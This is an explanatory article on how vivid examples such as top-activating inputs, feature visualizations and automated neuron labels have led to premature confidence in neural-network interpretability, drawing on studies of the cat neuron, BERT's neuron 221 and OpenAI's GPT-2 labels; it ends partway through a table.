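# How vivid examples and visualizations created premature confidence in AI interpretability

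## What counts as vivid evidence in interpretability?

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and chatbots. Nobody writes out the rules a network follows. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good, and even the network's makers cannot read the resulting program. From early on, researchers presented much of what they found as pictures, including the photographs that a part of the network reacts to most, synthetic images, and diagrams of connections. Later they also showed chatbots whose answers change when someone alters a number inside them. Such evidence is vivid because a reader can take it in at a glance and feel that they understand. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that a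 good graphic can produce this feeling whether or not it depicts the network faithfully.

### The cat neuron

In a famous early case from Google and Stanford, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabeled still frames from YouTube videos. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, they describe training the network only to reconstruct its input, then checking whether any single neuron, one of the network's basic computing units, had come to respond to cats.

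*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* tested neurons on 10,000 pictures of cat faces mixed with 18,409 other pictures. For each neuron, it tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds between the lowest and highest output, classified pictures above the threshold as cats, and kept the most accurate threshold. The best neuron classified 74.8% of the pictures correctly, but always answering "no cat" would score 64.8%. The best neuron in the same network before training scored 66.0%, and the best of 100,000 picture patches used as simple templates scored 67 or 68% (the paper gives two figures). Training had therefore produced a neuron that tracks cat faces better than the simple alternatives, but it still got about 7,200 of the 28,409 pictures wrong.

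Alongside these numbers, Le and colleagues showed the test pictures that activated the neuron most and an image they computed to activate it as strongly as possible, which looks like a blurry cat's face. They wrote that the results "confirm" that the network learns the concept of cat faces.

Public accounts of the cat neuron were simpler than the technical one. In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.*, the Google researchers Dean and Ng (2012) announced that a neuron had "learned to detect cats". Markoff's (2012) New York Times article, *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*, quoted Dean as saying, "It basically invented the concept of a cat." The article also discussed "grandmother neurons", hypothetical brain cells that each respond to one familiar face. Ng, however, told the newspaper that likening the network's parameters to synapses was "a loose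 and frankly awful analogy". Neither text gave the cat neuron's accuracy. The performance figures in them came from a different experiment, in which the researchers trained the network further on labelled images.

### Neurons, directions, features and circuits

A neuron takes in numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products. In many networks it then replaces any negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Suppose three neurons in the layer below respond to fur, pointed ears and wheels, and the weights on them are 1, 2 and −3. For a photograph of a cat, their activations might be 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5. The total is then 2.0 × 1 + 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = 3.5, which is also the activation. For a car, the inputs might be 0.5, 0 and 2.0, so the total is −5.5 and the activation is 0. (Real neurons have many more inputs and usually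 add a constant.) The label "cat" is not part of this calculation, and a researcher adds it after looking at which pictures give high activations.

A direction is a weighted combination of neurons that researchers can treat as a single neuron. If two neurons have activations of 3.5 and 1.0 on the cat photograph, a direction that weights them by 0.6 and 0.8 has an activation of 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 2.9.

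Researchers turned to directions partly because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that tries to separate such mixtures by rewriting a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list. Each item on the list is called a feature, and researchers hope each feature stands for one concept. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* uses a sparse autoencoder to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. (Olah and colleagues use "feature" more loosely, for any meaningful direction.) Here, "unit" means any neuron, direction or feature that a researcher is trying to interpret.

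A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, and the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. Olah and colleagues describe a car detector built from detectors for wheels and windows.

### What the reader sees

Top-activating examples are the inputs in a dataset that activate a unit most strongly. The reader sees rows of photographs for an image network, all of cats or all of wheels, and snippets of text for a language model, with highlights on the words that activate the unit most.

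A feature visualization is a synthetic image. Starting from some initial picture, an optimization procedure changes the pixels step by step so as to push one unit's activation as high as it will go. What comes out is often dreamlike, full of eyes or fur or repeated curves. (Anthropic also uses the term for its displays of highlighted text, which are top-activating examples.)

A circuit diagram shows boxes and arrows, or small pictures joined by lines, with the parts of a concept at one end and the whole concept at the other. It looks like an engineer's drawing of the network, but it usually omits most of the network.

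Editing and steering demonstrations show a change in a model's behaviour, usually by comparing its outputs before and after the intervention. Steering involves adding to the model's internal activations, or holding them at set values, while it runs. Other edits change the model's weights. Leavitt and Morcos cite work on an image generator in which manipulating certain sets of units controlled whether windows or people appeared in the pictures.

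### Three things an example can do

An example can suggest a hypothesis. A page of cat pictures that activate a neuron is a good reason to ask whether the neuron detects cats, even if someone picked the pictures by hand. Leavitt and Morcos, who are otherwise harsh critics of such pictures, call intuition an indispensable first step.

An example can also prove that something exists. One neuron that beats the baselines on cat faces is enough to show that training without labels can produce such a neuron, however many other neurons the researchers passed over to find it. Olah and Jermyn defend this kind of evidence in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. The cells Robert Hooke saw through his microscope were real, even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never reported them. Olah and Jermyn add the condition that the striking structure must not have come from somewhere else.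 Saliency maps, heat maps that mark the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a decision, can fail this condition because much of the structure in the map comes from the original photograph.

Finding neurons that respond to a concept is still a modest result. Leavitt and Morcos observe that it doesn't establish how many such neurons would appear by chance or whether the network uses them.

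Claims about what a unit does in general, or what the network does with it, need a test that they could fail. Olah and colleagues' work on curve detectors in InceptionV1 is a good model for testing generality. They drew artificial curves at many orientations and found that each neuron fired only near its expected angle, and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated natural images, one neuron stopped firing as its neighbour started. They also set weights by hand, following their own account of the mechanism, and the resulting neurons largely mimicked the originals. Even so, they did not rule out that some other, rare stimulus might activate the neurons.

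The usual test of whether a unit causes a behavior is to delete the unit and see how the network's performance changes. Leavitt and Morcos show how to make a claim specific enough for such a test to falsify. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function" is too vague. A stronger version is that deleting neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on pictures of round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron was. The rival hypothesis is that the network spreads the concept over many neurons, in which case removing the matching direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

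Deletion experiments have given mixed evidence on whether neurons that respond to one category, such as cat neurons, are especially important. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) removed neurons from image classifiers (not from the 2012 network) and found that those with a clear preference for one category were no more important than those with no obvious preference. However, Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes an experiment in which removing a single "snow" unit cut a network's accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. The two findings are probably compatible, because a unit can matter a good deal for one category but have little effect on a network's overall score. Reporting only one of these results would therefore be misleading.

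### How vivid evidence misleads

The examples may be selected, as top-activating examples always are. For their face neuron, Le and colleagues displayed the top 48 of 37,000 test pictures, about one in 770. They also printed histograms for the whole test set, so readers could check the rest. Without such a check, a pattern in the top examples can be a poor guide to the neuron's weaker activations, or can come from the dataset. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that the apparent meaning of one neuron in the language model BERT vanished when researchers switched datasets.

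Researchers also sometimes test a claim on the data that suggested it, which is circular analysis. Le and colleagues chose their best neuron and its best threshold using the same pictures that produced the published score of 74.8%. The harm here is small because they gave the untrained network and the templates the same advantage, and selection alone cannot explain a lead of nearly nine points over the untrained network. If they had published only the 74.8%, readers could not have known whether selection explained the result.

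The last failing is the lack of a comparison. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) included one for top-activating images. Using a network trained on handwritten digits and another trained on photographs, it compared the images that most strongly activated single neurons with those that most strongly activated random directions in the same layer. The images for random directions looked just as meaningful, so a row of similar pictures is not evidence that a particular neuron is special. The researchers judged this by eye, however, and *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites a measurement in which single neurons matched meaningful concepts more closely than random directions did. The experiment also used only trained networks, so it leaves open what an untrained network would show.

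### Premature confidence

Confidence is premature when a claim is stronger than the tests available at the time can support, even if later work confirms it. A properly hedged claim does not become premature because it later fails. One can therefore document premature confidence by comparing a claim's wording with the tests anyone had run by the date it was made.

In 2012, the evidence for the cat neuron consisted of the sorting test with its baselines and the two exhibits. Nobody had reported removing the neuron to see whether the network relied on it. The paper's word "confirm" somewhat overstates this evidence, and the newspaper quotation "invented the concept of a cat" overstates it much more. The two phrases have different authors and audiences, so it would be unfair to blame the paper for the quotation.

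A later case involves sparse autoencoders. In October 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* said the company felt, for the first time, that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models "is engineering rather than science". The company had tested the method on a small model, and the post named scaling up as the next challenge. "We feel" is a thin hedge for a claim about models many times larger. Problems that look a lot like scientific ones later turned up. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the concepts an autoencoder finds depend on the text used to train it, that a feature for refusing requests, found in chat data, failed to carry over to ordinary web text, and that the effects of steering vary widely from input to input. But the gap between claim and test was already visible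 in 2023.

Confidence can also vary within one text. Olah and colleagues called their three main claims about features and circuits "deliberately speculative", and introduced them with the story of a nineteenth-century biologist whose third claim about cells turned out to be badly wrong. Later, they judged that a feature visualization together with top-activating examples is "already quite a strong argument" about what a neuron detects. The speculative label applies only to the three main claims, so the later judgment has to rest on what people had tested by March 2020.

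The same check applies to sceptics. The AI Frontiers piece, a guest commentary that favours a rival approach, says that no interpretability finding has held up over time and that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". It cites five disappointments, too few to show that nothing has held up.

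## What do the inputs that excite a neuron most reveal about it?

Le and colleagues' cat neuron became famous partly through a display of the pictures that activated it most. Lists of a neuron's top inputs are quick to make and easy to read, but they can mislead, and the BERT neuron that AI Frontiers mentions is a well-documented example.

### How a list is made

To label a neuron, a researcher runs a collection of sentences or pictures through the network and records how strongly each one activates the neuron. She keeps only the ten or twenty with the highest activations. A person or a language model then examines these, decides what they have in common and writes a label such as "song titles".

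With text, the researcher also has to decide how to reduce many activations to one number per passage, because a language model computes an activation for every token (a word or piece of a word). Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, ranked passages by the highest activation at any token. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), which introduces a method for giving a unit several descriptions, ranks them by the average activation over 512 tokens. If a neuron activates strongly on one rare word, a passage containing that word will rank higher under Neo's rule but may barely move under PRISM's. The two rules can therefore produce different lists for the same neuron and corpus, even without cherry-picking.

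Ranking inputs by activation and keeping only the top few discards nearly all the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's activation is about 9 on song titles, 6 on sentences containing a date and 0 on everything else. In a corpus of 200,000 sentences, of which 50 are song titles and 20,000 contain dates, the top ten will all be song titles. But 99.8% of the sentences that activate the neuron contain dates, so a label based on the top ten would be wrong almost every time the neuron fired. In a corpus without song titles, the same procedure would produce the label "dates".

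### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found real neurons whose lists changed in this way. They ran 624,712 sentences from four text collections through BERT and recorded the activations in its final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences in one collection looked like song titles. In another they described dated events, and in a third they shared a different pattern. Anyone who read only one of these lists would have had a convincing label for the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

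The researchers then had annotators read sets of sentences without knowing how the sentences were chosen. Some sets held the top sentences for 25 neurons, others held the top sentences for 33 random directions, and 29 sets held sentences picked at random. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. Across the four collections, they found an average of about 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning would show one.

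Blinded annotators found patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons, which confirms what Szegedy and colleagues had judged by eye for images. The 14% figure shows that the annotators were not seeing patterns everywhere. Sorting sentences along almost any direction does collect similar ones, so it is a mistake to attribute their similarity to the particular neuron.

In another 38% of the random sets, one annotator saw a pattern and the other did not. On average, an annotator working alone found a pattern in about a third of the random sets (14% plus half of 38%). The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the BERT paper gives no confidence intervals. With samples this small, the two-point difference between neurons and random directions is not meaningful, but the gap of more than 60 points between either of them and random sentences is too large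 to be chance.

### Why almost any direction looks meaningful

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets. Each text collection covers only a small part of possible English, and BERT places sentences from different collections in different regions of its activation space. A neuron's top sentences are those furthest along one direction within the collection's region. They can share a theme that the direction itself doesn't represent, just as Italy's northernmost settlements are Alpine villages and Norway's are fishing villages.

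Another cause is local clustering. BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction, even a random one, tend to be neighbours with a good deal in common. This explains why random directions did as well as neurons. The remaining cause is annotator error, people's readiness to see a pattern where there is none. The random sets suggest that this error is real but too small to produce the 80% by itself.

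The paper also distinguishes concepts by how widely they hold. A global concept tracks a direction across all text, a dataset-level concept tracks it within one dataset but may fail in another, and a local concept describes only a small cluster of neighbouring sentences. On the map, June days grow longer towards the north everywhere on Earth, like a global concept. Incomes rise towards the north within Italy but not in general, like a dataset-level concept. The Alpine villages correspond to a local concept.

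A list of the top ten inputs looks the same whether the concept is local, dataset-level or global. To tell a dataset-level concept from a local one, a researcher has to look further down the ranking in the same dataset, and to establish a global one, she has to check other datasets. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that even success on other datasets doesn't show whether the model uses the direction. Testing that requires an intervention.

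### Units with several meanings

Neuron 221 seemed to change its meaning between collections. Other neurons have several meanings within one collection, and researchers call these polysemantic. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and car fronts, and one that Anthropic describes in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

A list of a neuron's top examples can hide some of what it responds to. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018) compared searching a corpus for the five-word phrases that most activate a neuron with constructing such phrases by optimization. For a neuron that helps a language model predict "race", the corpus search found only horse racing, while the constructed phrase also contained words from motorbike racing. Optimization also found stronger inputs. For a neuron that responds to food,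 the best phrase in the corpus reached an activation of 48, while a constructed string of food words that also included "fangs" reached 64.

The leading explanation for such units is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving the concepts overlapping patterns of activations. For example, again with invented numbers, a layer of two neurons could represent songs with the activations (1, 0), dates with (0.6, 0.8) and places with (0.6, −0.8). A later neuron can subtract 0.8 from the first neuron's activation and replace negative results with zero. This leaves 0.2 for songs and zero for dates and places, so the network can detect songs reliably even though the first neuron responds to all three.

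The scheme works only when concepts rarely occur together. A sentence with both a date and a place gives (0.6 + 0.6, 0.8 − 0.8) = (1.2, 0), which activates the first neuron more than any song does. Sentences with no song in them would then be at the top of that neuron's list. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) warns that even very basic interpretation methods become "perilous" under these conditions.

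Superposition is still a hypothesis, and the BERT result complicates the case for it. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, some of the observations that led people to propose it can be explained by neuron descriptions that change with the corpus. If a neuron looks like a song detector in one corpus and a date detector in another, it may represent both concepts, or it may represent neither and point towards a different cluster in each corpus.

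### What the lower activations show

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided the activations of neurons in an image classifier into five ranges. They used pictures in which people had outlined and named the objects. For each range, they searched for the combination of up to three named concepts whose outlines best matched the regions where the neuron's activation fell in that range. Earlier methods had matched concepts only to the top 0.5% of activations.

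The lowest activation range was nearly meaningless. Among 128 randomly chosen neurons, 93% had a catch-all label there, such as "black or blue or grey", and the method also produces such labels for an untrained network. In the next range up, 37% had a catch-all label, and in the top two ranges none did. In the higher ranges, neurons often showed what La Rosa and colleagues call progressive specialization, responding to general things such as buildings or sky at moderate activations and to specific objects at high ones. One neuron responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

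An earlier study judged that 31% of neurons had unrelated meanings in the top activation range alone. La Rosa and colleagues put the figure at about 85% when they counted all five ranges. They warn that these judgements are subjective, and their counting rule also raises the figure, because five labels are more likely to include unrelated meanings than one. The other 15% or so responded to related concepts in every range, and a list of top examples would have been a fair guide to those neurons.

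Language models show something similar. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) sorted news stories into world, sports, business and science categories and measured how strongly each category activated neurons in a Llama model from Meta. In the neurons that responded most, each category's activations formed a bell-shaped curve that overlapped only a little with the others. Neuron 1525 was mainly a science and technology neuron, and stories near the middle of its distribution were about microprocessors. Stories near the upper edge were about the business side of technology, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi. One near the lower edge reported that altering a single gene had produced marathon racers. A label based only on the strongest examples would have leaned towards business.

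Some of the evidence for polysemantic neurons is weaker. In GPT-2, more than 60% of the neurons ranked most important for one class of film review were also among the most important for the other. But the ranking used the size of the activations, so a neuron that is strongly active on most text would rank high for both classes without having two meanings.

Their causal test is more persuasive. Suppressing a neuron only within the activation range associated with one concept did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than silencing the whole neuron (14 points in the Llama model). At least in these classification tasks, different parts of a neuron's range play different roles.

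### Do diverse corpora avoid the illusion?

Neo and colleagues reply directly to the BERT paper. They studied "next-token neurons", whose outgoing weights closely match one word in the model's vocabulary and therefore make the model more likely to predict it. They argue that such neurons are more likely to behave consistently. They drew their 10,000 passages from The Pile, which mixes code, books, academic writing and other sources, and argue that a pattern found across many kinds of text is harder to dismiss as a quirk of one dataset. Each of their 50 sets of top passages came from at least two of these sources, and 46 came from three or more.

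The argument about next-token neurons is good because the weights provide evidence about the neuron's role that doesn't depend on any choice of examples. The argument from diversity addresses the narrowness of datasets but not local clustering, and the top passages for a random direction might also come from several sources. Neo and colleagues say only that their approach "may" avoid the illusion, and they acknowledge that they looked only at the strongest activations.

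PRISM also uses a broad corpus, a cleaned crawl of the web. For each neuron, it samples 1,000 passages from the top 1% of activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning and has a language model describe each group. Its descriptions of a GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had labelled "possibly monosemantic", or single-meaning, included quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and the articles "a" and "an". A single label can therefore be wrong even with a broad corpus, although reading 1,000 passages instead of ten helps expose the error. Because PRISM always produces five descriptions, it can describe a single theme in five ways, so it also measures how similar the descriptions are. Its human check was small, with one of its authors labelling six cases. The paper still lists dependence on the corpus as a limitation, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai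 and colleagues, 2025) lists illusions caused by dataset bias among the field's problems.

### Do narrower units avoid it?

The other response is to replace neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder, which *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes as the dominant remedy for polysemantic neurons. The resulting lists of examples often look more coherent. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the four pictures that most activated one example neuron showed unrelated things, while images generated for autoencoder features tended to share a visible theme. But BERT's random directions also produced coherent examples, so coherent lists can't show on their own that autoencoders solve the problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports interpretable-looking features even from networks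 with random weights.

Better evidence comes from checking whether a feature stays coherent below its top examples. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) divided features into five groups by how accurately an evaluator could recognize their examples. In the best group, accuracy stayed high from the strongest activations to the weakest, while in the other groups it fell more sharply as activations weakened. The top examples alone do not show which features stay coherent at weaker activations.

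PRISM's results are less favourable to autoencoders. It scored descriptions by how well they separated text that should activate a unit from text that should not, with 0.5 as chance. The best of each unit's five descriptions averaged 0.85 for neurons in GPT-2 XL and 0.71 for neurons in a Llama model, but only 0.57 for autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small and 0.54 for those in Google's Gemma. The Gemma features had the least accurate descriptions even though their sets of five were the most similar, which made each feature look as if it responded to a single concept. The comparison is imperfect because the neurons and features come from different models and the test covered only some of the units in three layers of each.

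Narrower units also introduce a new error, called absorption, in which a feature does not activate on some inputs that contain its concept. Training penalizes an autoencoder for the total activation of its features. Suppose one feature represents "begins with S" and another represents the word "short", and each has an activation of 1 when active. The word "short" activates both, for a penalty of 2. If the "short" feature also carries the information about the first letter, the general feature can stay off, which reduces the penalty to 1 with no loss of accuracy. If a share p of inputs contains both concepts and a share q contains only the general one, the average penalty drops from 2p + q to p + q.

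*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that matched words beginning with S well overall but did not activate on "short", where a feature for that word activated instead. Removing the "short" feature cut the model's margin for the correct first letter by more than 6 units, while removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. Even if every top example of the S feature began with S, the label "words beginning with S" would still be wrong about "short". Across many autoencoders, average rates of this failure, called absorption, reached about 35%, though this figure comes from one spelling task and depends on thresholds that the researchers set by hand.

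Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* objects more generally that methods that analyse a layer's activations in isolation, including sparse autoencoders, are likely to yield "features of the activations, not features of the model". The BERT result is an example, since BERT's activations had enough structure to make random directions look meaningful. But the objection applies less to the S feature, where removing a feature changed the model's answer in the way the explanation predicted.

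## When is a label tested on the data that suggested it?

A researcher might label BERT's neuron 221 "song titles" because the sentences that activate it most look like song titles. If she then checks the label by rereading those sentences, it will pass even if the neuron has nothing to do with songs. This is circular analysis, which neuroscientists also call double dipping.

### Double dipping with brain scans

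Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, warned that using the same data to choose what to analyze and then to analyze it was distorting results in brain research. In the same year, Vul, Harris and colleagues used this problem to explain the implausibly strong links that some brain-scanning studies had reported between brain activity and personality or emotion. A scanner divides the brain into many thousands of small cubes. Researchers correlated the activity in each cube with people's scores on, say, an anxiety questionnaire, kept the cubes whose correlation passed a threshold, and reported the average correlation of those cubes. That average was bound to be high because they had discarded the cubes with low correlations.

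The effect can be large even when the scores are pure noise. Suppose a computer draws 1,000 random scores from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The ten highest will average about 2.6. If the computer then draws a new score for each of those ten, the new scores will average about 0, give or take 0.3, because the 2.6 came entirely from selecting the highest scores.

The usual remedy is to select with one part of the data and measure with another.

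### Choosing the examples and naming the pattern

Repeating a brain scan can give a different result, but running the same sentence through BERT again gives the same activation, so the top ten sentences stay the top ten. To test the label, the researcher needs new sentences, so that she can check both whether other song titles activate the neuron and whether other sentences that activate it are song titles.

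A researcher's test of a label can become circular when she chooses the examples, because sorting sentences by activation also groups sentences that resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the neuron, as happened with random directions in BERT. It can also become circular when she names what the examples have in common, because she can choose from a huge number of descriptions and will keep one that fits. Suppose she has ten randomly chosen sentences and 1,000 descriptions, each with a 30% chance of fitting any given sentence. About ten of the descriptions will fit seven or more of her sentences, but any one of those would fit only about three of ten new sentences. This may partly explain why annotators working alone found patterns in about a third of the random sets in the BERT study.

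*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) advises researchers to test a label on data that was not used to write it.

### How OpenAI scored its labels

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) made the best-known attempt to automate both the writing and the testing of labels. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, they used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model.

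"Language models can explain neurons in language models" ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest activations, along with those activations, and wrote a short label. GPT-4 then simulated the neuron by taking the label and some excerpts without their activations, and predicting how strongly the neuron would activate on each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step and about 0 if they are unrelated.

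The researchers computed this score on ten excerpts, five containing some of the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. They included the top excerpts because random excerpts alone might leave nothing to correlate. If a neuron activates on one token in 10,000, a random sample of ten excerpts, or 640 tokens, will contain no activations about 94% of the time.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) wrote and scored each label on different excerpts, so their procedure was not strictly circular. They gave GPT-4 five top-activating excerpts to write the label, then scored it on another five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. But because they chose both top sets by highest activation, if the first set gives a misleading picture of the neuron's weaker activations, the second probably does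 too. The error would then have to show up in the five random excerpts.

OpenAI's announcement of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported labels for all 307,200 neurons, of which over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. Such labels, "according to GPT‑4", account for most of a neuron's top-activating behavior. This careful claim covers only the strongest activations of well under 1% of the neurons. OpenAI did not claim that a score of 0.8 meant a label was right 80% of the time.

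### The audit of 300 labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the best of these labels outside the top examples. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 with scores of at least 0.8 and treated each label as a prediction that the neuron activates on everything the label covers and on nothing else.

They built two sets of test sentences for each neuron. For the first, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the label covered and put each into a sentence. For the second, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered it. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the rest.

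They then computed precision, the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron, and recall, the share of inputs activating the neuron that fit the label. A neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", which lowers the label's precision. It also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia, which lowers the label's recall.

GPT-4's labels had an average precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50. Their F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), was 0.56. Labels paired with neurons at random had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's labels contained real information. But on average, more than a third of the inputs that fit a label did not activate its neuron at all, and half of the inputs that activated a neuron did not fit its label.

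The low recall is easier to excuse than the low precision, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI had claimed to describe only the strongest ones. But a neuron labelled "days of the week" should respond at least weakly to "Thursday".

The F1 scores also had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's scores, so among these 300 neurons, a higher score from OpenAI didn't indicate a better label. But OpenAI's scores for all 300 were between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to shrink when one of the quantities hardly varies. The result therefore doesn't show that a label scoring 0.9 is no better than one scoring 0.2.

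Many of the labels were also hard to test because they were vague. More than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to". For example, the label "mentions of pizza and related food items" doesn't specify whether lasagne or mozzarella should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous cases out of their tests, which was a fair way to evaluate GPT-4 but may have made the labels look better than they would in practice.

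### Which measure is precision?

Papers differ on which measure to call precision and which to call recall. Huang and colleagues, like Oikarinen and colleagues, treat the label as a predictor of the neuron's activation. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, treat the neuron as a detector of what the label names. They call the share of building pictures that activate a "building" neuron the neuron's recall, while Huang and colleagues would call it the label's precision.

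One neuron in a network that classifies scenes activated on 89% of pictures of buildings, but also on 72% of pictures without buildings. In a collection where one picture in ten shows a building, only about 12% of the pictures that activate this neuron would show one. If one counts only activations above 60% of the neuron's maximum, only about 2% of pictures without buildings activate it, so someone who looked only at the strongest activations would miss the problem.

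Precision and recall here have the meanings Huang and colleagues gave them. A label that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall.

### Do the labelled neurons affect the output?

A neuron can respond reliably to a concept that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses the concept, Huang and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with the value it had on a different sentence, a technique called activation patching. Suppose a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

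They grouped similar labels into a few common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together covered about 80,000 neurons. Their tasks included converting miles to kilometres, choosing the past tense and naming capital cities. For each task, they patched the neurons whose labels had the best OpenAI scores, starting with a small percentage and adding more.

On most tasks, the neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though those for numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by a simpler rule, that they activated on the relevant words and not on the other words in the test, had a much larger effect than either group. The labels were therefore of little help in finding the neurons that mattered for these tasks.

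This is weaker evidence against any single label than it may seem. Huang and colleagues never found a task in which patching one neuron changed the model's behaviour, and even in the first layer it took hundreds of neurons to account for most of the effect. If GPT-2 XL spreads each concept across many neurons, even a perfect label for one neuron would predict little about the output.

### How a wrong label gets a high score

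Huang and colleagues give an example of a label that can get a perfect score from OpenAI's method despite being wrong half the time. A neuron activates only on "2000", but its label is "years 2000 and 2001". The error lowers the score only if "2001" appears in the excerpts. If a share p of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 0.5% when p is 0.1%. If half the test sentences contain "2001", as in the audit's tests, the label's precision is 0.50.

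The formula leaves out the five top excerpts. A text that mentions 2000 may well mention 2001 too, so the chance of catching the error is probably higher than 0.5%. But catching it once would lower the score only slightly. Suppose each top excerpt contains "2000" once, one of them also contains "2001", and the simulation follows the label perfectly. The real activations are then 10 on the five "2000" tokens and 0 on the other 635, while the predicted activations are also 10 on "2001". The correlation is 0.91, so the label would still be among OpenAI's best.

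A real neuron in GPT-2 XL has the same problem. It activates at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", but Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that a label covering every "stop" gets a high score. The label has perfect recall because every activation falls on "stop", and the word's many other uses rarely appear in a handful of random excerpts. OpenAI's researchers knew about this from the start, as Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao, later the first author of the 2024 paper, with discovering the neuron and first noticing that the labels were too broad.

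EleutherAI, a research group that develops labelling tools, gives a similar example of the opposite mistake, a label that is too narrow. If a feature activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the label "'stop' after 'don't'" has perfect precision but misses every "won't stop".

Gao and colleagues warn that the problem grows with the size of the autoencoder, because larger ones have rarer and more specific features. Measuring precision directly with GPT-4 as the simulator was extremely expensive, so they used a cheaper method whose labels are patterns of tokens with gaps. For each activating passage, the program finds the shortest ending that still activates the feature to at least half the original strength, then checks which of the remaining tokens it can blank out. It builds the pattern from up to 16 activating examples and measures recall on another 16, so the pattern isn't tested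 on the examples that suggested it. The pattern for one feature had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and the pattern for another had 0.06 and 0.05. Such patterns can express only very simple labels.

### Sanity checks for the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues asked which scoring methods can distinguish a correct label from one that is too broad or too narrow. Their introductory example is a neuron that responds to pets. The test set has six pictures, two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates on the dogs and the cat. The last column of the table gives intersection over union (IoU), the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

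| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

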